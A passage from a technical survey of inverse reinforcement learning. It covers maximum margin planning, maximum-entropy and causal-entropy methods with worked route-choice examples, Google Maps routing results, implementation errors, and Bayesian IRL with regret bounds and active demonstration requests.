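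The driving experiment had no true reward. One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, on a three-lane motorway where the car always went faster than the traffic. Five of the 15 features described the car's lateral position, and the other ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers chose a policy for each style by inspection, and every chosen policy qualitatively reproduced its style. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, spending 59.8% of the time there, compared with 60.4% for the learned policy. The match was less close in the "nasty" style, where the driver tried to hit other cars and spent 47% of the time in the right lane, compared with 58% for the policy, but the learned reward for collisions was positive, as expected.

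Abbeel and Ng say the weights generally make intuitive sense. But in the "middle lane" style, the driver was supposed to ignore other cars, yet the weights for the chosen policy include a small positive reward for hitting them. They also penalise the right lane nearly twice as heavily as the left, although the driver used neither.

### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted a reward that they could take to new maps. Their training data consist of several maps, each with a path that a person has drawn on it. For each map, the weights should satisfy

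w·f(demonstrated path) + ζ ≥ w·f(other path) + L(other path)

for every other path, where f gives a path's feature totals. The loss L can count the cells that a path visits and the demonstrator didn't, so a path that strays further has to score worse by a wider margin. The slack ζ allows violations at a price, and the method minimises the total price plus a penalty on large weights.

The learner fits the weights by repeating two steps. It first adds the loss to the current rewards, which makes the wrong cells more attractive, and finds the best path on this altered map. It then shifts the weights towards the demonstrator's feature totals and away from that path's. If the demonstrator's path crosses ten cells of road and two of grass, and the competing path crosses six of road and five of grass, the road weight rises in proportion to 4 and the grass weight falls in proportion to 3. The learner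 can find the best path with any fast route planner, so it can handle large maps.

On satellite images, a single example path taught the planner to follow roads in a separate region, and a different example taught it to hide among trees. Ratliff and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the next move directly. It predicted the correct move 70% to 85% of the time, but the paths it produced matched the training data poorly.

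The method has trouble when demonstrators make mistakes or are inconsistent, because no weights can then rank every demonstrated path above all the others. Suppose drivers face the same choice ten times, taking route A seven times and route B three times, with a loss of 1 for a route other than the demonstrated one. If the penalty for a violation is proportional to its size, the best fit makes the reward for A exactly 1 higher than for B, ignoring the separate penalty on large weights. The difference would also be 1 if the split were six to four or nine to one. With squared violations, which Ratliff and colleagues used in their experiments, the fitted difference is 0.4 and depends on the split. In both cases the planner always takes A, and the method gives no probability that a driver will take B, unlike the maximum-entropy method that researchers later compared with it on taxi routes.

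Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, treat this as a basic choice in any method that infers objectives from decisions. The method can either require the decisions to be exactly optimal or penalise them for falling short. Chan and colleagues recommend the penalty when the data are noisy or people behave inconsistently. But allowing for suboptimal decisions only helps with occasional errors. If a demonstrator always cuts corners, the best fit is a reward for cutting corners. Ratliff and colleagues accept this because their stated aim is to mimic the behaviour, whatever reward may lie behind it.

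### Doing better than the demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee has the same limitation. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) points out that a learner that matches the demonstrator's totals will do about as well as the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator does badly. The paper's method avoids this when the designer knows the sign of each weight, for example that speed is good and short gaps are bad, even without knowing how much each matters.

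They set up a game in which the learner chooses a mixture of policies ψ and an opponent chooses the weights. After the designer reverses the sign of every bad feature, the weights are all non-negative and add up to 1. The learner looks for

v* = max_ψ min_w [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

which is its advantage over the demonstrator under the least favourable weights. This is never negative, because for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the demonstrator, and in a game of this kind it makes no difference who moves first.

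In the worked example, the solution uses the policy with totals (8, 3) on 40% of trips and the one with (5, 1) on the other 60%. Its average totals are (6.2, 1.8), with more speed and fewer short gaps than the demonstrator's (6, 2). The advantage is 0.2 for any weights with the right signs. The projection method's mixture, at (5.79, 2.14), was slightly worse than the demonstrator on both features.

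Syed and Schapire solve the game by repeatedly computing the best policy for the current weights, then shifting weight toward the features on which that policy lags behind the demonstrator. The final mixture includes every computed policy in equal proportion. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's method.

Both methods were tested in a driving simulator. A fast demonstrator who didn't care about collisions had 1.1 per second. The projection method copied this exactly, while the game method drove equally fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly, had 2.23 collisions per second and kept leaving the road. The projection method copied all of this, while the game method drove at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road. But the game method behaved exactly the same with no demonstrator, so in that test the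 good behaviour came entirely from the designer's choice of features and their signs, and the demonstrations added nothing measurable.

A wrong sign would therefore seriously harm the result. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, but this forces v* to zero, and the method goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

Syed and colleagues later formulated the whole game as one linear programme. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells, it took 589 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's value, while the fastest version of the original algorithm took 1,470 seconds. The linear programme improved less on poor demonstrators. When the demonstrator cared only about staying on the road and the weights were drawn at random, the original algorithm's policy averaged 9.74, the linear programme's 8.12 and the demonstrator's 7.49. Both methods have the same theoretical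 guarantee, but when several policies beat the demonstrator, the linear programme may return one of the weaker ones.

### Christiano's reading of the algorithm as mimicry

Christiano thinks Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is a form of imitation. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he describes the reward in each round as a classifier that separates the human from every policy found so far. The reinforcement learning step then looks for a policy that the classifier classifies as the human. On this reading, the algorithm will never outperform the expert and will copy "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration.

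This claim holds for the matched mixture, within the small tolerance, but not for every policy on the list. If the true reward were speed minus short gaps, the demonstrator in the worked example would score 4 and the policy with totals (8, 3) would score 5, so a person inspecting the list might choose that policy. But if short gaps counted three times as much, the same policy would score −1 and the demonstrator 0. The person would therefore need to know something about the weights.

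Christiano is more concerned about a learner that can't do everything the human does. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, and the learner can't. Collecting stars then perfectly distinguishes the human from the learner, so the algorithm may reward only stars. The learner tries to collect them and scores very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score without them. An algorithm that tries to match every feature total therefore lacks the advantage Christiano described in his earlier argument for IRL over cloning, where the IRL learner settled for the behaviour it could manage.

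His remedy is for the human to look at the learned weights, stop collecting stars and let the algorithm train again. He expects this to be harder when people and machines perform a task in very different ways. The remedy is plausible with a linear reward, where the person can read the coefficients directly, but later adversarial methods use neural networks, which have no such list.

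## Fitting a reward by maximum entropy

Many different mixtures of policies can match a demonstrator's feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns whichever one it reaches. In the worked example, that mixture produced a slow trip full of short gaps about one time in eleven. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) instead uses the principle of maximum entropy, a rule from statistics. Of all the probability distributions that fit the known facts, the rule selects the one that adds the least information beyond those facts. This is the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P log P, which is largest when every option is equally likely. Here the options are whole paths, and the known facts are the demonstrator's average feature totals.

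### From feature matching to path probabilities

Let f(x) be the feature totals of path x and f̃ their average over the demonstrations. The task is to maximise

−Σ P(x) log P(x), subject to Σ P(x) f(x) = f̃ and Σ P(x) = 1

The standard method gives each constraint a multiplier: θ for the features (one number per feature) and λ for the probabilities. Setting the derivative with respect to P(x) to zero gives

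−log P(x) − 1 + θ·f(x) + λ = 0

and therefore

P(x) = exp(θ·f(x)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(x′)) over all paths x′

The multipliers θ now act as reward weights. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with whole paths as the options and the rationality parameter absorbed into the weights.

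To find θ, the learner maximises the average log probability of the demonstrations, which is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ) when actions have certain outcomes. Its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(x) f(x)

or observed features minus expected features. If people's paths contain fewer short gaps than the model expects, the weight on short gaps goes down. When the gradient reaches zero, the features match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. The function being maximised has no lesser peaks where the search could get stuck.

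### Three ways across a park

Suppose ten people walk to the same place, and the model has two features, minutes and lawn crossings.

| Route | Minutes | Lawn crossings | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Lawn | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Long way | 14 | 0 | 1 |

With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third, for an average of 10 minutes and 0.33 crossings. The walkers averaged 9.6 minutes and 0.2 crossings. The gradient is (−0.4, −0.13), so both weights fall. The search ends at −0.486 per minute and −3.199 per crossing.

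These weights are easy to check by hand. The path and the long way differ only by four minutes, and people chose the path seven times as often, so four minutes of walking lower the reward by log 7 = 1.946, or 0.486 per minute. The lawn saves another four minutes, which alone would make it seven times as popular as the path. It was only 2/7 as popular, so crossing it must lower the reward by log 7 + log(7/2) = 3.199, as much as 6.6 minutes of walking.

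Now suppose the choice is between a 12-minute path and a 4-minute route across a lawn. Their rewards are −5.838 and −5.145, and the difference of 0.693 gives the lawn route a probability of 2/3.

This prediction is less well supported than its decimal places make it look, because it depends on only three people. In the original data, two of the three took the lawn route, which was 8 minutes shorter than the long way and crossed the grass, exactly as in the new choice. If one of those two had gone the long way instead, the prediction would be 1/3.

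It also assumes that people mind an extra minute as much on a short walk as on a long one, that all lawns are alike, and that people choose as consistently as before. Larger weights could come from either more consistent choices or stronger preferences, and the fit can't distinguish the two. The exchange rate of 6.6 minutes doesn't depend on how consistently people choose, because it is a ratio of weights, but the probability of 2/3 does.

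The model also assumes that all ten walks reflect the same preferences. Perhaps eight of the walkers would never step on grass, however long the detour, and the other two don't mind it. The data could look the same, but only two in ten would cross the new lawn.

Finally, the result depends on which routes the model includes. Suppose there were really two 10-minute paths, one on each side of a pond, and all seven people took the left one. Both paths have the same values for the two features, so maximum entropy gives each a probability of 35%. The refitted weights are −0.313 and −1.812, and a crossing is now equivalent to 5.8 extra minutes instead of 6.6, although nobody behaved differently. With only the three original routes, the feature averages determined the probabilities, so maximizing entropy had no effect.

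Ten walks also give only a rough estimate of the averages. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result that allowing for this uncertainty is equivalent to penalising the absolute values of the weights. The penalty would matter if nobody had crossed the lawn, because without it the best fit would push the lawn's weight towards minus infinity.

### Adding up paths without listing them

Twenty junctions in a row with two ways onward at each already make more than a million paths. The learner avoids listing them by working backward from the destination and then forward from the start. When actions have certain outcomes, the backward pass sets Z = 1 at the destination and computes, for every other state,

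Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′)

where r(s, a) is the reward for action a and s′ is the state it leads to. Z(s) adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths from s onward. The probability of an action is its share of that sum:

P(a | s) = exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′) / Z(s)

The forward pass starts at the origin with probability 1 and uses these action probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over states gives the expected feature totals used in the gradient.

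Suppose the path and the lawn route in the park share their first two minutes, up to a gate. From the gate, going round the lawn takes 8 minutes and crossing it takes 4.

1. Backward from the destination, going round contributes exp(−0.486 × 8) ≈ 0.0204 and crossing contributes exp(−0.486 × 4 − 3.199) ≈ 0.0058. So Z(gate) ≈ 0.0262, and a walker at the gate goes round with probability 0.78.
2. At the start, heading for the gate contributes exp(−0.486 × 2) × 0.0262 ≈ 0.0099 and the long way contributes exp(−0.486 × 14) ≈ 0.0011. The walker heads for the gate with probability 0.9.
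3. Forward from the start, the model goes round the lawn with probability 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.7, crosses it with probability 0.2 and takes the long way with probability 0.1.

The expected totals are 9.6 minutes and 0.2 crossings, the same as the observed ones, so the gradient is zero.

Loops can make this calculation diverge. If a walker can keep circling and every junction offers two ways onward, each extra block doubles the number of paths. The sum stays finite only if each block's penalty exceeds log 2 = 0.693, which at 0.486 per minute means the block must take more than about 1.4 minutes to walk. With shorter blocks, the sum grows without limit even though every step has a negative reward. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, prove the general condition, which concerns the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponentiated rewards.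 They saw the training loss spike when rewards came close to zero, and managed this with careful starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

### Choosing a path or choosing each turn

The Boltzmann-rational model is usually applied to single actions, and it values each action by the best route that remains after it. Its probabilities differ from the path-level model's when some actions leave more routes open than others. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths, two of which share their first step. The path-level model gives each path a probability of 1/3. The action-level model splits the first choice evenly, so the separate path gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. These probabilities change when the paths are travelled in reverse, because the paths then branch at different points. In the park example, with the same weights, the action-level model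 gives the long way a probability of 12.5% rather than 10%, because it counts only the better of the two routes beyond the gate.

Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a defect, since the best route under the reward may not be the most probable one. But the path-level model also behaves oddly, because a street gains probability by leading to many slightly different routes. Which model is better depends on how people choose routes.

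The 2008 paper compared them on taxi trips in Pittsburgh. GPS units recorded 25 drivers covering more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The researchers discarded about 30% of roughly 13,000 trips as too short, circular or noisy. They used a fifth of the rest for training and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The reward's 22 features were the miles on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the counts of each kind of turn. Each model received a trip's start and destination and predicted its route.

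| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-level, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-level, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Path-level maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The path-level model led the action-level one by only about one percentage point of distance, though the difference was statistically significant. Its lead was clearer in the average log probability of the routes drivers took, which was −6.85 under the path-level model and −7.91 under the action-level one. A typical route was therefore nearly three times as probable under the path-level model.

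A learner can also use the path probabilities to guess where someone is going. For each possible destination, Ziebart and colleagues add up the exponentiated rewards of all routes there from the person's current position, divide by the same total from the starting point, and multiply by the destination's prior probability. If a driver has been heading west for ten minutes, an eastern destination becomes unlikely because the trip so far would be a poor way to reach it.

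### Routes in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues later applied IRL to a road network with 200 million states. They used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, all from a two-week period. The features included predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and road type. Training the worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years.

To make this feasible, they divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. They also merged road segments where a driver has no choice of turn, and split junctions with unusually many exits to save memory. Together, these two changes to the graph made training 2.7 times faster with almost no loss of accuracy. Starting the backward pass from the best route's value at every node, instead of from the destination alone, saved another 16% of training time.

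Barnes and colleagues' new method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, combines the older ones. It considers all routes for the next H steps and assumes that people take the single best route after that. With H = 0 it becomes maximum margin planning, with H = 1 the action-level model, and with unlimited H the path-level model. The best setting was H = 10, which was more accurate than the path-level model and trained 70% faster. They suggest that people may weigh nearby alternatives and only approximate what comes later. The result fits that explanation but isn't direct evidence of how drivers think.

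On worldwide driving data, the share of trips that the model predicted exactly rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, compared with fastest routes adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. This is the relative gain of 16% in the paper's abstract. The gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers was 24%, in a smaller test area. Comparing the IRL methods on driving in nine metropolitan areas, where the hand-tuned baseline scored 42.7%, shows where the gain came from:

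| Method | Linear reward | Neural network plus a weight for every road segment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Action-level | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Path-level maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The richer reward adds four to five points to every method, while the new method beats path-level maximum entropy by only 0.2 points (p = 0.051). So the choice between modelling paths and turns hardly mattered here, although both approaches did much better than maximum margin planning.

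Much of the richer reward is local knowledge. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a weight for that segment that cancelled the error. Such a weight improves routes along that road, but it can't be used to infer what people want on other roads. Rewards trained in one region also did worse in others.

The researchers recorded the trips while people were using the app's navigation, so some drivers were presumably following its suggestions. Their routes are weaker evidence of their preferences than unguided trips would be. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users prefer.

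The paper uses IRL instead of copying drivers' turns partly for speed. The reward for each segment can be stored in a database and used by an ordinary route planner for any destination, whereas a copied policy would have to run at every step of every requested route. According to the paper, the final rewards serve online routing requests, but its accuracy figures measure agreement with past trips, not whether users preferred the new routes.

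### When outcomes are random

On a road map, a turn leads where the driver expects. To handle uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's weight by the probabilities of its transitions:

P(x) ∝ exp(θ·f(x)) Π T(s′ | s, a)

They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. When randomness has a large effect, the model treats lucky outcomes as something people can choose.

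Suppose a walker can take a 10-minute road or a path over a railway line. The path takes 2 minutes if the gates are open and 22 if they are shut. Each happens half the time, so the path is slower on average, at 12 minutes. With the earlier weight of −0.486 per minute, the formula still gives the path a probability of 96%. It also implies that walkers who take the path will find the gates open more than 99.9% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

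*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains this by moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential. An outcome with a probability of one half then lowers the exponent by log 2 = 0.693, as much as 1.4 minutes of walking does. In this calculation, the 8 minutes that open gates save over the road more than make up for that penalty.

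This also distorts what the learner infers. If minutes are the only feature, the formula gives the railway path a probability of at least 49%, whatever weight they have. If three quarters of people sensibly take the road, the learner has to attribute that to something else, such as a dislike of railways.

The solution is to let each action depend only on what the person knows when taking it. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced the entropy of the whole path with the causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty in each action given the states so far:

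H = E[−Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Gleave and Toyer use this discounted form. They show that the entropy of a whole path equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions, so maximising the sum favours actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the unwanted transition entropy "bonus entropy".

Maximising causal entropy while matching features leads to a set of equations known as soft value iteration:

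Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]
V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)
π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These are the ordinary equations for an optimal policy, except that the log of summed exponentials replaces the maximum over actions. The expectation E averages over chance outcomes before exponentiation, so the railway path has a value of −0.486 × 12 and a probability of 27%. The gradient is still observed minus expected features. Gleave and Toyer also derive the method as maximum likelihood. This derivation allows neural-network rewards, but the maximum-entropy justification doesn't hold for them.

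*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the causal model is identical to the 2008 one when every action has only one possible outcome. The road studies would therefore get the same results from either version.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove that the causal model has the smallest worst-case log loss of any predictor that is given the feature averages and receives each state only as it occurs. They tested it on a simulated helicopter, using five noisy demonstrations of hovering. Maximum margin planning learned a reward whose best controller performed poorly, because no reward made the noisy flights optimal. The best controller for the causal-entropy reward did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost function, and often better. The researchers made the demonstrations by adding random noise to an optimal controller, so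 the errors were the kind that the model handles best.

In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called causal entropy the most popular formulation of IRL, and researchers are still extending it. For instance, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to mean-field games, which model very large populations of interacting agents.

### Errors in common implementations

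Online code for the 2008 method may not implement the model described in the paper. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method's published algorithm and a 2010 revision compute the expected features only approximately, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. They report that most online implementations follow these algorithms.

The proof uses a task in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The published forward pass therefore computes the same visit frequency for every state, whatever the reward. But the path formula gives more probability to paths through rewarding states, so it implies different visit frequencies. The gradient computed from the forward pass stays the same however much the weights change, so the search keeps moving them in the same direction.

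Snoswell and colleagues wrote an algorithm that computes the path model's expected features exactly. They tested it on a 16-square grid of slippery ice with 50 demonstrations. Their error measure was how much value a policy optimal for the learned reward loses under the true reward, summed over all states. The exact algorithm's error was 55.2, compared with 634.0 for the 2008 version and 596.7 for the revision.

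The algorithm is "exact" in that it follows the path formula faithfully, including the formula's mistake about luck. In the task from the proof, actions make no difference, so the visits would really be equal. On the ice, even an optimal policy reached the goal in only about 82% of attempts. When Snoswell and colleagues removed the failed attempts from the demonstrations, the exact algorithm's error fell to zero, as one would expect from a model that treats an unlucky slip as a choice. They didn't compare their algorithm with the causal version, which is more natural for slippery ice.

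They also tested the algorithms on taxi data from Porto, with 13,551 trips for training and 5,808 for testing. The exact algorithm predicted routes better than a shortest-route rule, while the 2008 algorithm did far worse than that rule, as did a model with random weights. Each turn in this road network has only one possible outcome, so random transitions can't explain the 2008 algorithm's poor result. The varying trip lengths may explain it, since the older algorithms assume that all demonstrations are equally long. The exact algorithm handles varying lengths by padding shorter trips with a dummy state that leaves the learned reward unchanged.

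The Porto result doesn't necessarily undermine the Pittsburgh one, because Ziebart and colleagues trained on a limited set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible routes. A programmer can catch this kind of error by testing the code on a problem small enough to list every path. With both weights at zero, the expected totals for the three routes in the park should be 10 minutes and a third of a crossing.

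## Keeping a probability distribution over rewards

The maximum-entropy fit to ten walks across the park returned a single pair of weights, although one walker's change of route would have halved one of its predictions. Bayesian IRL instead keeps a probability for every candidate reward and updates it with each observed action. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), introduced the method. It starts from a prior P(R), which states how plausible each reward is before anyone acts, and combines it with the Boltzmann-rational model:

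P(R | D) ∝ P(R) Π exp(β Q\*(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b; R))

The product runs over the state–action pairs in the demonstrations D, and Q\* is the value of taking an action and then following the best policy for R. The result is the posterior over rewards.

The choice of prior depends on the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, one concentrated near zero when most states have negligible reward, and one with peaks at both extremes when a few states are goals. They also prove that if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which is sharply peaked at zero. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* reports that Choi and Kim interpreted maximum margin planning and maximum-entropy IRL in a similar Bayesian way. The tie-breaking rules in those methods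 can therefore be read as assumptions about which rewards are likely.

### Does crossing the lawn cost anything?

Suppose each minute of walking has a reward of −0.5, and crossing a lawn adds either −4 or 0, with equal prior probability. A person takes a 10-minute path instead of a 6-minute route across the lawn. The path has a total reward of −5. The lawn route has a total reward of −7 if the person minds crossing and −3 if not. With β = 1, the person would take the path with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 if they mind crossing and 0.12 if not, so the posterior probability that they mind is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88.

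| Assumed β | Posterior for "costs 4" after one choice | After two such choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The person behaves identically in both rows. With β = 0.25, the learner would need to see eight choices to reach 0.98. Its confidence therefore depends on a parameter whose value researchers usually assume.

The learner's confidence also depends on treating each choice as fresh evidence. If someone compared the routes once and has taken the path out of habit ever since, the learner would still become almost certain within a week.

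Ramachandran and Amir treat the denominator in the formula as part of a constant, but it changes with the reward, and later papers write it out. The path costs 5 under both hypotheses, so without the denominator the person's choice would give no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

### Sampling by a random walk

With two hypotheses, you can compute the posterior by hand. With a separate unknown reward for every state, there are far too many candidates, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples with an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

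1. Pick a random reward from a grid of possible values and find its best policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward at random. If the current policy is no longer optimal under it, solve the task again, starting from that policy.
3. Move to the new reward if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay put.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

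In the long run, the walk spends time at each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. In the lawn example, it would accept a proposed move from a penalty of 4 to no penalty about 14% of the time. Accepting a move depends only on the ratio of the two rewards' probabilities, so there is no need to add up the probabilities of all possible rewards.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. It recovered rewards and policies closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. They also proved that the walk converges in polynomial time under a uniform prior, but the proof leaves out the denominator and requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They consider this shrinking harmless because the rewards can be scaled up again afterwards. With β fixed, though, smaller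 rewards imply more erratic choices, so the proof assumes a more erratic demonstrator as the number of states grows.

### Acting on the average or planning for bad cases

A learner can minimise expected regret over the posterior by planning with the posterior's mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove this using the fact that a fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so averaging the value over many reward functions gives the same answer as computing it once for the average reward function.

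After one path choice, a learner that assumes β = 1 has a mean penalty for crossing the lawn of 0.88 × 4 = 3.5, so it takes a shortcut only if that saves more than about seven minutes. With β = 0.25, the mean penalty is 2.5 and the threshold is about five minutes. If a shortcut saves six minutes, the first learner goes round and the second crosses, because they make different assumptions about how reliably people choose.

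A cautious learner can give up some average performance to do better in bad cases. Suppose the person had crossed the lawn, and the learner still assigned a probability of 0.12 to crossing having a penalty of 4. The mean penalty is then about 0.5, and a learner that plans with the mean would cross to save four minutes. A learner that optimises its average result over the worst 10% of the posterior would go round, because crossing has a penalty of 4 in all of those cases.

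*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on 100 random grids of 64 cells, with 25 demonstrated steps in each. It scored policies on a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 100 (the best possible). With near-exact sampling, planning for the worst tenth of cases raised the average score in those cases from 59.9 to 62.1, a difference within the margin of error. Scores under the true reward were almost the same (75.4 and 75.8). With a faster approximate method, planning for the worst tenth raised the worst-case score by 0.7 points but lowered the score under the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9.

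Keeping the whole posterior over rewards is wasted effort if nobody uses it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes a sampler that was slower and noisier than a gradient method that returns a single reward. The researchers still averaged its samples into one reward, and left risk-averse planning and asking the person questions for future work.

### Bounding how much a policy could lose

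A posterior can also be used to estimate how bad a policy might be. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) draw rewards from the posterior and compute a given policy's regret under each one. They then take a high percentile of these regrets, such as the 95th, which is called the value at risk in finance. A finite sample can underestimate this percentile, so they use a slightly higher rank. With 1,000 samples, they would use the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th. This correction assumes independent samples, but neighbouring steps of a random walk are correlated, so in practice the walk has to be longer.

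They tested the bound on 200 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, using optimal demonstrations of 100 steps and policies from Abbeel and Ng's projection method. The average bound at the 95th percentile was 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. The bound was at least as high as the true regret in 98% of cases. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire was 142.59 after one demonstration, although no policy in these grids could have a regret above 10. That earlier bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

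However, Syed and Schapire's bound holds for any reward that is linear in the features, while Brown and Niekum's depends on the prior and on the demonstrator model. Both assumptions suited the grid experiments, because Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards at random, in line with their uniform prior, and set β to 100 knowing that the demonstrations were perfect. When they made the demonstrator act at random 20% of the time and set β to 50, the bounds often fell below the true regret. The bounds were accurate for β values above 1 and up to 10.

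A driving test shows what the posterior adds to feature matching. Brown and Niekum gave the learner one demonstration of 100 steps, in which a car avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. They then bounded the regret of three other policies, averaging over 20 runs:

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from feature totals | Bound from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
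| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-total bound assumes the least favourable weights, whether or not the demonstration makes them plausible. It ranks the careful driver last because that driver keeps to the right and so has very different lane totals from the demonstrator, who wandered between lanes. The posterior gives little probability to rewards under which lanes matter more than collisions, since the demonstrator kept changing lanes for no reason but never hit anything.

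### Deciding what to ask and when to stop

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) uses this kind of bound to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. It divides the policy's regret by the difference in value between the best policy and a random one, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the random policy. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when the 95th percentile of this ratio falls below a threshold the user chooses.

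They compared this rule with two simpler ones in four simulated tasks. One stops when the learned policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy correctly predicts a held-out set. The Bayesian rule was more accurate than the first at detecting when there were enough demonstrations, since a policy can stop changing just because successive demonstrations are alike. It was about as accurate as the held-out test, and in the two tasks with discrete states it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations. It wrongly declared the demonstrations sufficient less than 5% of the time until about a fifth of them were suboptimal.

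Eleven people then taught the robot through an online interface. With a threshold of 0.3, the Bayesian rule stopped after demonstrations in 22% of a gridworld's states, compared with 45% for the settling rule and 64% for the held-out test. In a driving task, the figures were 25%, 69% and 60%. Participants rated the Bayesian rule's policies slightly higher on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in simulation. Trinh and colleagues suggest this is because people chose informative examples, while the simulator chose states at random.

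The robot can also choose where to request a demonstration. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes asking about the starting state with the highest value at risk. When Trinh and colleagues added this to their stopping rule, the robot needed about 13% fewer states. But Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that high regret from one starting state may result from a bad choice much later on the route.

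They also show that an earlier method, which asks for demonstrations where the person's actions are hardest to predict, can fail completely. One of their gridworlds contains a "jail" cell that nobody can leave. Every action there is equally good, so the demonstrator acts at random. Watching more demonstrations doesn't make those actions easier to predict, so the learner can keep asking about the jail forever without learning anything.

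Under their own rule, PAC-EIG, the learner requests the demonstration expected to reveal most about whether its current actions are good enough. An action is good enough if it loses less than ε(1 − γ) compared with the best one, because discounted losses of that size at every step add up to at most ε. The learner needs to know the rewards only precisely enough to judge this. If no shortcut saves more than four minutes, for example, it needn't find out whether the penalty for crossing the lawn is 3 or 4. Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed to make regret above ε unlikely, and describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect demonstrators. The bound requires a finite number of states and a known β.

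### Making the calculation cheaper

PolicyWalk is slow because it may have to solve the task again for every candidate reward. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by learning from demonstrations that someone has ranked in pairs. Its method, Bayesian reward extrapolation, applies the Boltzmann-rational model to each pair, treating the two demonstrations as the options and the total reward along each as its value. The learner therefore never has to find an optimal policy.

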